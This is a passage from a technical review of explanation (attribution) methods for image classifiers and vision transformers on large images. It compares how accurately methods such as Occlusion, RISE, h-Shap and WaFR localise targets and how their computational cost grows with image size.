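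Small models can have high-norm tokens too. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on more models and found that the small OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. It also distinguished high-norm tokens from artefacts in attention maps, which earlier work had treated as one fault. DINOv2-L's attention maps showed bright artefacts at tokens with ordinary norms, so checking norms alone can miss a distorted attention map.

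Removing the high norms from a ViT's tokens doesn't make them indicate where the object is. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) compared each patch token with the CLS token and recorded how often the most similar patch lay inside the object's bounding box. For convolutional networks, it used the average of the last feature maps in place of the CLS token.

| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
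|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Images with captions | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

Registers slightly lowered the score in both cases. Shi and colleagues also masked the patches most similar to the CLS token, the network's summary of the image. Masking more than half of the image this way didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the least similar 70% lowered accuracy by up to 60%. A map of this similarity is therefore unfaithful as well as badly placed, because it highlights the patches that contribute least to the classifier's accuracy.

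Shi and colleagues attribute this to what they call lazy aggregation. Training labels describe the whole image, and attention lets information about the object spread into the many background tokens, where the CLS token can collect it. When they restricted attention in a small ViT to local windows, the top patch fell inside the box 59.8% of the time instead of 50.1%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%.

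### Does image size change the artefact?

None of these studies counts high-norm tokens in one trained model at several input sizes. Instead, they vary the model, its training or its patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues drew maps at each model's normal input size and at 800 × 800 pixels, but they discuss only comparisons between models. In several tests, they also defined high-norm tokens as the top 2% of all tokens, which sets the share in advance. Measuring whether the share changes with image size would require a fixed cut-off, such as the norm of 150 that Darcet and colleagues used.

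In the closest experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a ViT with patches 28 pixels wide instead of 16. This reduced the number of tokens in a 224-pixel image from 196 to 64 and lowered the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. The top patch then fell inside the object's box 52% of the time instead of 44%, while accuracy dropped from 62% to 55%. If the proportion of background tokens is the cause, a wider view should make the maps worse, but a higher-resolution photograph of the same scene should not. However, the experiment also changed how much detail each token holds, and it measured similarity to the CLS token, not the number of high-norm tokens.

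The theory behind registers allows two opposite predictions. If the network needs a fixed amount of storage, the number of high-norm tokens should stay about the same as the image grows, and their share should fall. If the network reuses every patch that resembles its neighbours, the number could rise steeply, because enlarging a photograph makes neighbouring patches more alike. If their share stayed at 2.37%, there would be about 5 high-norm tokens among 196 and about 97 among 4,096. The three-version design described for convolutional networks, with reduced, re-enlarged and original copies of each photograph, could distinguish between these cases.

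### Stretched position embeddings

A ViT trained at 224 pixels typically has a 14 × 14 grid of learned position embeddings, one for each patch. A 1,024-pixel image needs a 64 × 64 grid. Software usually enlarges the learned grid by interpolation, so each new position gets a blend of the nearest learned embeddings. Moving one patch to the right then covers 1/64 of the image's width instead of 1/14. If the larger image shows the same scene, each object keeps its place on the learned grid. In a wider view, an object with the same width in pixels covers a smaller part of that grid than it would have in training.

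Vision transformers can tolerate some stretching of their position embeddings. *GridPE* (2024) tested small ViTs trained at 224 pixels on other image sizes, using several kinds of position embedding. Modest enlargement improved accuracy with every kind, but further enlargement reduced it with most. Touvron and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with ResNet-50, which has no position embeddings, so stretched embeddings can't be the only cause.

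Interpolation can also break a pattern that the network relies on. *Window Attention is Bugged* (2023) examines Hiera, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows in its early layers. Its position embeddings learn a pattern that repeats once per window. If windows are 8 tokens wide and interpolation stretches the embeddings to twice their size, the pattern repeats every 16 tokens, so each 8-token window receives only part of it. The paper proposes a window-aware position embedding that can be resized without this mismatch.

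Darcet and colleagues plotted where high-norm tokens occurred in DINOv2 across many images and found vertical stripes, which they attributed to interpolation. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens had a high norm. During training, the original software shrank a 16 × 16 grid of embeddings to 7 × 7 without antialiasing, the smoothing that normally precedes a reduction in size, so some columns of the grid received larger updates than others. The stripes disappeared in models trained with antialiasing.

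Stripes in an attention map could therefore come from the resizing software rather than the scene. Averaging the maps of many unrelated photographs would reveal such stripes, because they would stay in place while the scenes blurred together. None of this work measures how much stretched embeddings reduce the accuracy of attribution maps on larger inputs.

### Tiles and thumbnails

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words. A ViT first encodes the image as tokens, a small connector network converts them into a form that a language model can process, and the language model generates the answer from them and the question. An attention map for such a model usually shows the attention weight from the first word of the answer to each image token.

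Some models resize every photograph to the same size. *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) describes how LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, resizes its input to 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into 24 × 24 patches, or 576 tokens. If a better camera retook our original photograph at 1,024 pixels, the target would be 60 pixels wide after resizing and cover about 18 tokens. In the wider view, it would be 13 pixels wide and cover less than one token.

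Other models keep more detail by cutting the photograph into tiles. *Head-Aware Visual Cropping* (2026) describes one such scheme, AnyRes, in which the model encodes the tiles together with a thumbnail of the whole image. With LLaVA-1.5's input size, a photograph 1,344 pixels square would give 16 tiles and one thumbnail, or 9,792 tokens before any compression. The target then appears twice, once in detail in a tile and once much smaller in the thumbnail, so a method that draws a single map has to combine the two. A target can also straddle a tile boundary, as on tiled pathology slides.

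A model doesn't necessarily use the added detail. *FOCUS* (2025) reports that models given tiles and a thumbnail struggle to identify the few relevant tokens among the many from the tiles. According to *Head-Aware Visual Cropping*, only a small subset of attention heads links the answer to the right region, while most heads add noise. An attention map averaged over all heads includes that noise.

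### Can attention maps find small details?

Zhang and colleagues studied whether models miss small details because they attend to the wrong place or because the details are too blurred to read. They used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, and grouped the questions by how much of the image the text fills. They gave each model an extra, enlarged crop around the correct text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

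| Model and input | Under 0.5% of image | 0.5% to 5% | 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, photograph only | 39.4 | 47.7 | 50.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, with crop | 70.0 | 65.4 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o, photograph only | 65.8 | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o, with crop | 75.6 | 81.3 | 71.7 |

The crop helped LLaVA-1.5 most when the text was smallest, so at least part of the model's difficulty came from text size. To measure where models attended, Zhang and colleagues divided the attention each image token received for the question by the attention it received for a general request to describe the image. This cancels out tokens that attract attention regardless of the question, such as high-norm tokens. They then divided the total inside the correct box by the average total for all boxes of the same size. In four open models, this ratio was well above 1 in most layers and about as high for wrong answers as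 for right ones.

The researchers conclude that the models attend to the right place even when they can't read the text. But the ratio is a lenient measure. Like lift, it compares a map with chance. If the text fills 0.5% of the image, a ratio of 3 means only about 1.5% of the map's total lies inside the box, and the map's highest point could easily be elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on larger photographs, from a test set called V* whose images are all more than 1,000 pixels in size. They used each model's own map to choose a crop, and gave the model both the crop and the photograph. In one version they computed the map on the shrunken photograph. In the other they divided the photograph into blocks smaller than 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, computed a map for each block and joined the maps. Without a crop, LLaVA-1.5 answered 42.4% of the questions correctly and InstructBLIP,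 another open model, answered 35.6%.

| Model | Map used to choose the crop | From shrunken photograph | Block by block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Relative attention | 47.6% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Gradient-weighted attention | 49.7% | 57.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Pixel gradients | 45.0% | 46.1% |
| InstructBLIP | Relative attention | 38.7% | 42.4% |
| InstructBLIP | Gradient-weighted attention | 42.4% | 37.7% |
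| InstructBLIP | Pixel gradients | 42.4% | 37.2% |

Relative attention was far more useful for LLaVA-1.5 when the model processed the photograph in blocks, which suggests that shrinking the photograph had erased many of the details the map was supposed to find. But InstructBLIP's gradient-based maps became less useful in blocks, possibly because a map computed separately for each block can peak strongly even when the block contains nothing relevant. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that pixel gradients were sometimes high in areas of constant colour, such as blue sky, and filtered those areas out.

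These results are indirect evidence about the maps because they measure the models' answers. The crops for LLaVA-1.5 were 336 to 672 pixels wide, so a map could miss a small target by more than 100 pixels and still produce a useful crop. *LookWise* (2026) finds that attention locates regions more efficiently than methods that search the image step by step, but raw attention maps make precise localisation difficult. It also describes a model that answered wrongly even though it received the correct region. The model was asked what a road sign prohibits and given a crop of the words "SLOW DOWN", which it repeated instead of answering "speeding".

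A direct test would run the same model on several sizes of the same photograph and compare the maps at each size with outlines of small targets. None of the experiments described here does this for tiled photographs.

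## How does the cost of an explanation grow, and can adaptive search contain it?

The time an explanation takes is roughly the number of model evaluations multiplied by the time per evaluation. When a convolutional network processes an image whole, the computation per evaluation grows with the number of pixels, whatever the attribution method. An image 8,192 pixels wide has 1,337 times as many pixels as one 224 pixels wide. A vision transformer's computation can grow even faster because of its attention matrices. Attribution methods differ mainly in how many evaluations they need, so a better method can save time by needing fewer.

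### Methods with a fixed number of evaluations

Saliency and Grad-CAM need one evaluation of the network at any image size. In the settings that Danese and colleagues use, SmoothGrad needs 25 and Integrated Gradients needs 51. On scenes 2,048 pixels wide, Grad-CAM took 0.002 seconds, Saliency 0.003, Integrated Gradients 0.13 and SmoothGrad 3.5. SmoothGrad took longer than Integrated Gradients with about half as many evaluations. The number of evaluations alone does not predict the time because the timer covered the whole call, including work outside the network.

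Memory can be a tighter limit than time. To compute gradients, software must keep the values each layer produced in the forward pass. ResNet-50's first layer outputs 64 feature maps at half the image's width and height. At 4 bytes per value, these take 3.2 megabytes for a 224-pixel image and 4.3 gigabytes for an 8,192-pixel one, and the network has dozens more layers. Software that runs only the forward pass can discard most of these values as it goes. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, compared several methods on images of up to 1,200 × 1,600 pixels and found that memory limits affected GradientExplainer and DeepExplainer most, both of which work backwards through the network.

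Score-CAM runs the model once for each feature map, using that map to mask the image. ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 feature maps, so Score-CAM needs 2,048 forward passes at any image size. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found it about eight times slower than gradient-based class activation maps. A graphics card can process many small images at once, which probably keeps the gap from being larger. Fewer large images fit in the card's memory, so the gap could widen as images grow.

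### Larger regions or more passes

Perturbation-based methods have to choose how large the hidden regions should be. Occlusion shows the choice most clearly. It evaluates the intact image once and then hides one square at a time, so with adjacent squares of width w it needs

passes = 1 + (L/w)²

The squares can either stay a fixed width in pixels or grow with the image. In the table, "work" is the number of passes times the number of pixels per pass, relative to the 224-pixel image.

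| Image width | Passes, 32-px squares | Work | Passes, 7 × 7 squares | Width of each square | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 px | 50 | 1 | 50 | 32 px | 1 |
| 2,048 px | 4,097 | 6,850 | 50 | 293 px | 84 |
| 8,192 px | 65,537 | 1.75 million | 50 | 1,170 px | 1,337 |

If the squares have a fixed width, the number of passes grows with L² and the total work with L⁴. Keeping the number of squares fixed instead limits the growth in work to L², but the map loses detail.

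### Methods that hide many regions at once

RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP, Sobol and HSIC hide several regions in each pass and work out afterwards how much each one mattered.

RISE starts with a small grid, usually 7 × 7, and keeps each cell with probability π, usually .5. It enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, shifts it at random and multiplies the image by it. After N such masks m₁, m₂, …, the score of pixel p is

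map(p) = (1 / Nπ) Σᵢ f(x masked by mᵢ) · mᵢ(p)

A pixel scores highly if the model's output tends to be high when the masks leave that pixel visible. The usual number of masks is 8,000 for ResNet-50 and 4,000 for VGG-16. Danese and colleagues use 4,096 on large images.

LIME groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels. It makes about 1,000 copies of the image with random subsets of superpixels hidden, runs the model on them and fits a linear regression that gives more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficient of each superpixel is its attribution. With 50 superpixels, the average one has the area of a square 32 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image and 1,159 pixels wide in an 8,192 × 8,192 image.

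KernelSHAP fits a similar regression, but chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are n image regions, and the Shapley value of region i is its average effect on the score over all sets C of other regions:

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(C and i visible) − f(C visible) ]

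An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ evaluations for an image of n pixels. Teneggi and colleagues point out that even a 10 × 10 pixel image would take tens of trillions of years at one nanosecond per evaluation, so every practical method approximates.

Sobol measures how much of the variation in the score comes from each cell of a grid. It draws two sets of random masks, then forms one more set for each cell by swapping only that cell's values. With 32 masks per set and an 11 × 11 grid, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 passes. HSIC instead measures the statistical dependence between each cell's visibility and the score, using the same set of 1,536 random masks for all the cells.

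The table shows how much computation these methods need on a large image. It also includes WCAM, which perturbs groups of wavelet coefficients instead of regions, and MoXI, which selects important patches by testing pairs of them. The measured times and growth orders come from Danese and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their formulas, using patches 32 pixels wide.

| Method | Passes at 2,048 px, usual settings | Time | Growth with fixed-size patches | Passes at 8,192 px, 32-px patches |
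|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 50 | 0.21 s | L² | 65,537 |
| KernelSHAP | 1,002 | 4.9 s | L² | at least 65,536 |
| WCAM | 6,288 | 14.3 s | L² | 524,304 |
| Sobol | 3,936 | 4.2 s | L² | 2.1 million |
| MoXI | 19,306 | 13.6 s | L⁴ | 2.1 billion |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 1.6 s | no rule | chosen by the user |
| RISE | 4,096 | 136 s | no rule | chosen by the user |
| LIME | 1,000 | 171 s | no rule | chosen by the user |

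The times come from synthetic scenes and small networks on a fast graphics card. LIME took about 160 times as long per pass as Sobol, so much of its time probably went into preparing masks and fitting the regression. With a larger network, the number of passes would matter more.

Despite the lack of a rule, a fixed number of masks may not be enough at every image size. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) varied the grid that RISE uses. Grids with fewer than 6 cells per side gave stable but coarse maps, while those with more than 12 gave noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000. In *Believe The HiPe*, Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) add that larger inputs need more masks and that users cannot know in advance how many will be enough.

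Halving the width of the grid cells multiplies the number of masks needed by roughly 16. Suppose a target fits in one cell, and hiding it lowers the score by a fixed amount. With cells half as wide, the target is divided among four of them, and each accounts for about a quarter of the drop. The random error in each cell's average score must then also fall to about a quarter, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of masks. If the image instead grows because the view is wider, and the cells keep their size in pixels, the effect of the target's cell need not shrink. The number of masks must still increase, but by less, because there are more background cells that could score higher than the target's cell by chance.

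### Searching from coarse to fine

Most of a large image is usually irrelevant to the score, so a method that tests every part at full detail wastes most of its forward passes. Hierarchical methods test large regions first and divide only those that seem to affect the score.

Teneggi and colleagues' method, h-Shap, cuts the image into quadrants and treats them as four players. Four players have 2⁴ = 16 possible subsets, so 16 passes give their exact Shapley values. Quadrants above a threshold become the next images to divide, and the rest drop out. The process stops at a chosen smallest region. If n is the number of smallest regions in the image and k of them are relevant, the cost is at most

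passes ≤ 16 · k · log₄ n

An image 8,192 pixels wide contains 4¹⁰ regions of 8 × 8 pixels, so finding a single relevant region takes at most 160 passes. If relevant regions are everywhere, the search would have to visit the whole tree, which would take about 5.6 million passes, five times as many as Occlusion with 8-pixel squares.

This bound is useful only if the discarded quadrants were irrelevant. Teneggi and colleagues guarantee this for models that give a positive answer whenever at least one relevant region is visible. A classifier that flags a blood smear if it contains at least one infected cell comes close to meeting this condition. For such models, h-Shap gives exact Shapley values when its smallest regions are single pixels. With regions of 8 × 8 pixels, it guarantees only a cosine similarity of at least 1/8 with the exact map.

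h-Shap was 10 to 100 times faster than other Shapley-based methods on blood smears and street scenes, and it marked the annotated objects more accurately. But its maps of malaria parasites failed when the smallest region was 5 pixels wide, because the model could not recognise an infected cell from such a small fragment. The smallest region should therefore scale with the target's size in pixels. This means it should grow with the image when a higher-resolution camera captures the same scene, but not when the image is larger only because it covers a wider view.

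Cooper and colleagues' HiPe uses overlapping regions so that a target on the boundary of one region still falls inside another. It lays an 8 × 8 grid over a 224-pixel image and replaces each block of 2 × 2 cells with its average colour. On an 8,192-pixel image the first grid is 13 × 13, so the first blocks are 1,260 pixels wide. HiPe adds each drop in the score to the map and ignores increases. It then halves the cells and continues only where the map exceeds the midpoint between its lowest and highest values. A single strong peak raises this midpoint and excludes most of the image from the search at once. The search ends when no region exceeds the midpoint or the blocks are about 4 pixels wide.

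On everyday photographs, HiPe took just under 1 second per map, while RISE took 24 to 26 seconds. HiPe's Pointing Game score was slightly lower on both collections (85.6% against 88.9%, and 54.6% against 55.6%). The number of passes depends on the image. On three collections of large images, Danese and colleagues measured medians of 586, 925 and 1,661 passes.

PartitionSHAP repeatedly halves the image along its longer side and computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped features. When it divides a group, it keeps every other group either entirely visible or entirely hidden. This removes most of the possible subsets, but according to the documentation of SHAP, the software library that includes the method, the number of evaluations needed for an exact result still grows with the square of the number of features. Each halving doubles both the number of groups and the number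 of combinations of visible and hidden groups in which to test them. For the 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 image, an exact result would take about 2.5 billion evaluations. In practice, the user sets a limit. Danese and colleagues allowed 5,000 evaluations, which took 846 seconds on a 2,048-pixel scene.

The shape of the regions also affects how much computation an explanation needs. A straight cut can divide an object among several regions, all of which then need further testing. *ShapBPT* (2026) reports that a hierarchy based on the image's content locates objects with fewer divisions on average. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) finds that both straight cuts and ordinary superpixels violate consistency properties that Owen values need across levels. It proposes a segmentation that satisfies these properties and lets the method skip parts of the tree. But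 building a hierarchy for each image also takes computation. ShapBPT's memory use grows with the number of pixels, and it took 41 seconds on the 2,048-pixel scene with 1,000 passes.

### How WaFR works

WaFR (Wavelet Find-and-Refine) combines a search with a regression. At 224 pixels, the reference size of its models, Danese and colleagues use only the regression, with 1,024 passes in total. On larger images, they run the search first. They hide a region by replacing its pixels with the average colours of a 16 × 16 grid of blocks, which removes detail but keeps the rough colour of each part of the image.

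The search runs as follows:

1. Evaluate the intact image.
2. Divide it into 4 × 4 squares, hide each in turn and record the change in the score, Δ(Q).
3. Keep every square for which |Δ(Q)| is more than a quarter of the largest |Δ| at the same depth.
4. Split each of these squares into quadrants and test all four.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide or the passes run out.

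The absolute value in step 3 means that the search also examines regions whose removal raises the score. The number of times it can split a square is

depth = log₂(L / (4 × 8)), rounded up

Each split costs four passes. If the search splits at most k squares at each depth, it needs at most

passes ≤ 17 + 4k · depth

For an 8,192-pixel image, the depth is log₂ 256 = 8. With one split at each depth, the search needs 17 + 4 × 8 = 49 passes, and the regression adds 127 more.

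| Step | Width of squares | New passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact image | – | 1 | 1 |
| Starting grid | 2,048 px | 16 | 17 |
| Split 1 | 1,024 px | 4 | 21 |
| Split 2 | 512 px | 4 | 25 |
| Split 3 | 256 px | 4 | 29 |
| Split 4 | 128 px | 4 | 33 |
| Split 5 | 64 px | 4 | 37 |
| Split 6 | 32 px | 4 | 41 |
| Split 7 | 16 px | 4 | 45 |
| Split 8 | 8 px | 4 | 49 |
| Random masks | 512 px | 127 | 176 |

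Occlusion would need more than a million passes to test every 8-pixel square of an 8,192-pixel-wide image. On synthetic scenes with a single target, WaFR's average rose from 168 passes at 256 pixels to between 188 and 222 at 8,192, depending on the model. Each doubling of the width added 4.7 passes, close to the 4 that the formula gives for k = 1. WaFR still located the target in nearly every scene.

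However, each pass takes more computation as the image grows. At 8,192 pixels, 176 passes cover as many pixels as 235,000 passes at 224. In two timed scenes, WaFR needed 208 passes at 4,096 pixels and 176 at 8,192, yet its time rose from 1.10 to 5.20 seconds. The search therefore avoids the extra passes needed to test more places, but not the extra computation of running the network on a larger image.

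### From the search to a finished map

A pixel's score from the search combines the results for every tested square that contains it. If ℓ(Q) is the depth of square Q, |Q| is its area and ℓ(p) is the depth of the smallest tested square around pixel p, then

tree(p) = Σ_{Q containing p} 2^(ℓ(Q) − ℓ(p)) · max(Δ(Q), 0) / |Q|²

The formula gives small squares much more weight. If hiding an 8-pixel square and hiding the 16-pixel square around it each lower the score by 1, the smaller square contributes 32 times as much.

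Large parts of the image never get beyond the coarse squares, and the regression ranks these. WaFR divides the image into 16 × 16 patches, shows the model 127 random combinations of them and fits

score ≈ β₀ + sum of the effects sⱼ of the visible patches

There are 256 unknown effects and only 127 results, so the fit must also assume that a few simple patterns explain most of the response. WaFR builds the effects from single patches and Haar wavelets, which contrast parts of a square block of patches with each other. It penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero.

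A sparse result gives many patches the same effect, often exactly zero. To separate them, WaFR computes a second estimate dⱼ for each patch, the average score with the patch visible minus the average with it hidden. The two combine as

a = s / max|s| + 0.15 · d / max|d|

The finished map first ranks the squares that have a positive search score and are smaller than a regression patch, which is 512 pixels wide in an 8,192-pixel image. These squares are ordered by tree(p). All other pixels follow in order of a, with negative values. If the search finds no such squares, a alone is the map.

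### What each part contributes

Danese and colleagues removed the parts of WaFR one at a time. Without the search, the Pointing Game score on the synthetic scenes fell from .997 to .665, and EPG on the industrial photographs of VisA fell from .668 to .246. Without the regression, the Pointing Game score did not change, but AUROC on VisA fell by .120 because the search alone ranks unexplored areas poorly. Results on the fidelity measures were mixed. The search alone scored better on Deletion with logarithmic steps, while the full method scored better on ROAD, which replaces removed pixels with plausible ones.

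The colour used to fill hidden regions affects the number of passes as well as the map. When Danese and colleagues used plain grey instead of average colours, the average number of passes rose from 98 to 143 on VisA and from 101 to 122 on Real-IAD, the other industrial collection. Grey removes a region's colour along with its detail, so more of the large squares change the score enough to be split.

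The wavelets in the regression made a negligible difference to localisation on large images, but they were useful at 224 pixels, where the regression produces the whole map. With them, ResNet-50 needed 51 masks to reach an Insertion score that took 127 without them.

Stricter or looser settings change the cost moderately. Lowering the threshold from a quarter to a tenth of the largest change raised the average number of passes on VisA from 236 to 329 without improving Deletion. Reducing the smallest square from 8 to 4 pixels took about 25% more passes and raised EPG by .059.

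Search did better than the regression alone on larger images but worse on smaller ones. On mosaics 448 pixels wide, search gave ResNet-50 a GridPG score of .889 with 373 passes, while the regression alone gave .802 with 1,024. On ordinary 224-pixel photographs, the regression alone was better on all three fidelity measures, with a Deletion score of .040 against .056 (lower is better).

### When the evidence is spread out

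The formula for the number of passes includes k, the number of squares split at each depth, which depends on the image. With a model that averages the evidence from all targets, the number of targets affected WaFR's number of passes far more than image size did. Increasing the targets from one to 16 raised the number of passes from 178 to 585 in a 1,024-pixel image and from 201 to 772 in an 8,192-pixel image. WaFR found at least 95% of the targets in both cases.

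A single large target has a similar effect, because it spans many small squares. In 8,192-pixel crops of pathology slides, the average number of squares that WaFR split rose from 3.3 at the first depth to 27.4 at the last. Across the real images, the search averaged 76 to 435 passes, depending on the collection and image size.

The slow growth on the synthetic scenes therefore applies only when the view widens around a target of constant size. If a higher-resolution camera captures the same scene, the target covers more squares. If every 16-pixel square on the target qualifies for splitting, the last round takes about 25 passes when the target is 40 pixels wide and about 523 when it is 183 pixels wide. If the smallest square keeps its width in pixels, the number of passes in this round grows with L², as it does for Occlusion. Letting the smallest square grow with the image would avoid the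 extra passes, but the map would show no more detail than before.

WaFR limits each search to 1,921 passes and, if too few remain, splits the squares with the largest changes first. None of the searches on the real images reached the limit, though one used 1,857. For very diffuse evidence, such as a texture across the whole image, the limit would keep the number of passes down by leaving some regions unexplored.

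### When hiding a region changes nothing

Adaptive search relies on the assumption that a region with little effect on the score contains nothing worth finding. This assumption can fail when an image contains two identical targets, A and B, in different places. Suppose the score is 1 when both are visible and 0 when both are hidden.

| How the model combines the targets | Drop when A is hidden | Score when only A is visible | Shapley value of each |
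|---|---|---|---|
| One is enough | 0 | 1 | .5 |
| Average of both | .5 | .5 | .5 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | .5 |

If either target alone produces the full score, hiding only A or only B changes nothing. Hiding one region at a time therefore gives no reason to examine either. HiPe shares this weakness. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it misses features whose combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

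In a real network the two copies rarely have exactly the same effect. Hiding the stronger one lowers the score slightly, and because WaFR's threshold is relative to the largest change, even a slight drop can start a refinement. Danese and colleagues show two examples, in which WaFR finds one of two copies and one of four. They then tested eight trained networks on 2,048-pixel scenes with two or four copies of the target. WaFR, h-Shap, Occlusion and RISE each recovered between 29% and 70% of the copies.

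The low result for h-Shap is surprising because its guarantee covers models for which one target is enough. h-Shap runs the model on images in which only one quadrant is visible, and each copy of the target gets a full score there. The settings may explain the failure. Danese and colleagues ran h-Shap with its authors' relative threshold, the 70th percentile of the scores at each depth, which can discard a quadrant that contains a copy. The trained networks may also not have followed the rule that one target is enough.

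The weaknesses are reversed for a model that needs both targets, A and B. Hiding either target removes the whole score, so WaFR examines both. When all 16 targets in an image were necessary, it found 98.8% of them in 591 passes. But h-Shap hides everything outside a quadrant before dividing that quadrant further. If A and B lie in different quadrants, the score is 0 no matter which part of A's quadrant is visible, so the search stops.

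WaFR can also miss a weak target next to a strong one, even if the model simply adds up their effects. If one square lowers the score by 1 and another lowers it by 0.2, WaFR splits only the first. Evidence for and against a category can also cancel out inside one large square. Both problems are more likely in a wider view, because each starting square covers more of the scene. A wider view can also contain more copies of the same lesion or defect, whereas recapturing the same scene adds none.

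Square boundaries were less of a problem for WaFR than for h-Shap. Danese and colleagues moved a target onto the corner where four squares meet at every depth, so that no square contained all of it. WaFR's highest point still fell on the target in every scene, because hiding a quarter of the target lowered the score, and the search took 201 to 270 passes. For h-Shap, local AUROC fell from .885 for an aligned target to .522 for one centred on the corner. h-Shap depends on the model recognising a visible fragment, which is harder than detecting that part of an otherwise visible target is missing.

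Random masks partly protect against redundancy because they sometimes hide every copy at once. If one copy is enough and each is visible half the time, hiding a particular copy lowers the average score by .5 when there are two copies, but only by .125 when there are four. Each additional copy halves the effect, so RISE needs about four times as many masks to detect it. WaFR's 127 masks may explain why its average AUROC on these scenes stayed at .974 with two copies and .942 with four, although the search had missed many of the copies.

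## Do maps still find the right region as images grow?

Whether maps still find the right region depends on how the image grew. If the image takes in a wider view, methods whose regions grow with it point to a small target less and less often, while methods that search down to small regions still find it most of the time. If the image shows the same scene in more detail, maps of small targets tend to improve, and maps of large ones can get worse. The evidence on wider views comes mainly from Danese and colleagues, who tested their own method, WaFR, against 12 others. There is less evidence on added detail, and most of it comes from chest X-rays.

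### How the size experiments work

Danese and colleagues cut nested squares from large images at native resolution and generated explanations for each, so their larger inputs only widened the view. They did not test, on any of their four image collections, what happens when a better camera adds detail or when software enlarges the file.

| Images | Image side | Target | Image–size pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
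| Synthetic scenes | 256 to 8,192 px | checkerboard, 16 to 256 px | 2,680 |
| VisA (industrial) | 512 to 1,168 px | defect | 255 |
| Real-IAD (industrial) | 512 to 2,992 px | defect | 368 |
| CAMELYON16 crops (lymph-node tissue) | 512 to 8,192 px | lesion | 384 |

Each synthetic scene contains one checkerboard among squares with four other patterns, and small convolutional networks detect whether the checkerboard is present. For the other three collections, the researchers fine-tuned versions of ResNet-18, a small ResNet.

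For the synthetic scenes, Real-IAD and the tissue crops, the classifiers had to recognise at least 90% of images with a target and 90% of images without one, at every size. A poor map is therefore unlikely to be due to a classifier that performs badly at that size. But the requirement also narrows the evidence, because only two Real-IAD product categories, regulators and terminal blocks, had a classifier that met it.

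The industrial classifiers also use log-sum-exp pooling, in which the strongest cells dominate the score, instead of ResNet-50's usual average pooling. Average pooling dilutes a small target as the view widens, so an ordinary ResNet-50 might give worse maps on the same images.

### Industrial photographs

Real-IAD shows the trend most clearly because the same 92 images appear at all four sizes. The table's values for a random map are estimates based on its average EPG of .029.

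| Method and measure | 512 px | 1,024 px | 2,048 px | 2,992 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, EPG | .566 | .380 | .158 | .086 |
| HSIC, EPG | .552 | .316 | .112 | .058 |
| RISE, EPG | .091 | .025 | .007 | .003 |
| Random map, EPG | .086 | .022 | .005 | .003 |
| Occlusion, local AUROC | .801 | .849 | .847 | .796 |
| RISE, local AUROC | .935 | .971 | .968 | .961 |

Occlusion's EPG falls to less than a sixth of its starting value as images grow, but a random map's EPG falls much faster, so Occlusion improves from about 7 times chance to about 34 times. Its local AUROC hardly changes.

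EPG falls mostly because Occlusion's squares widen from 73 to 427 pixels. A defect's bounding box has, on average, about the area of a square 150 pixels wide. At 2,992 pixels, even maps with their whole score in the right square would therefore have an average EPG of at most .12. Occlusion reached .086, so its maps are coarse but mostly mark the right part of the image.

The same arithmetic helps explain the steepest drop on Real-IAD, where HSIC's Pointing Game score fell from .63 at 512 pixels to .07 at 2,992. HSIC, like Occlusion, divides the image into 7 × 7 cells, and a random point in the correct cell would land on the defect at most 12% of the time. Its local AUROC was still .838 at the largest size, so a user who looked at the region around the brightest point would usually find the defect, even though the point itself usually missed it.

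WaFR, which can search down to much smaller squares, had a Pointing Game score between .79 and .86 at all four image sizes. Its EPG averaged .895 overall. PartitionSHAP ran only at 512 and 1,024 pixels, and the paired comparisons with it imply that WaFR's EPG averaged about .905 at those two sizes and about .885 at the two larger ones.

RISE scored about as well as WaFR in the Pointing Game at 512 pixels, but it fell behind by .090, .118 and .291 at the next three sizes. Its local AUROC stayed level with WaFR's at every size. RISE shifts its masks randomly, which gives its maps finer variation than HSIC's fixed grid allows.

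One method, h-Shap, improved as the view widened from 512 to 2,048 pixels. Its EPG rose from .304 to .467 and its local AUROC from .515 to .764. Its AUROC at 512 pixels is close to its score on synthetic targets centred on a corner between regions. Defects may have been near such corners in the smallest squares and farther from them in the larger ones, but Danese and colleagues do not test this.

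The largest VisA images are only a little more than twice as wide as the smallest. From 512 to 1,024 pixels, WaFR's EPG barely changed, from .678 to .683, while Occlusion's fell from .359 to .246. Most of the other VisA sizes are the largest squares that fit within particular photographs, so differences in score between those sizes partly reflect different products.

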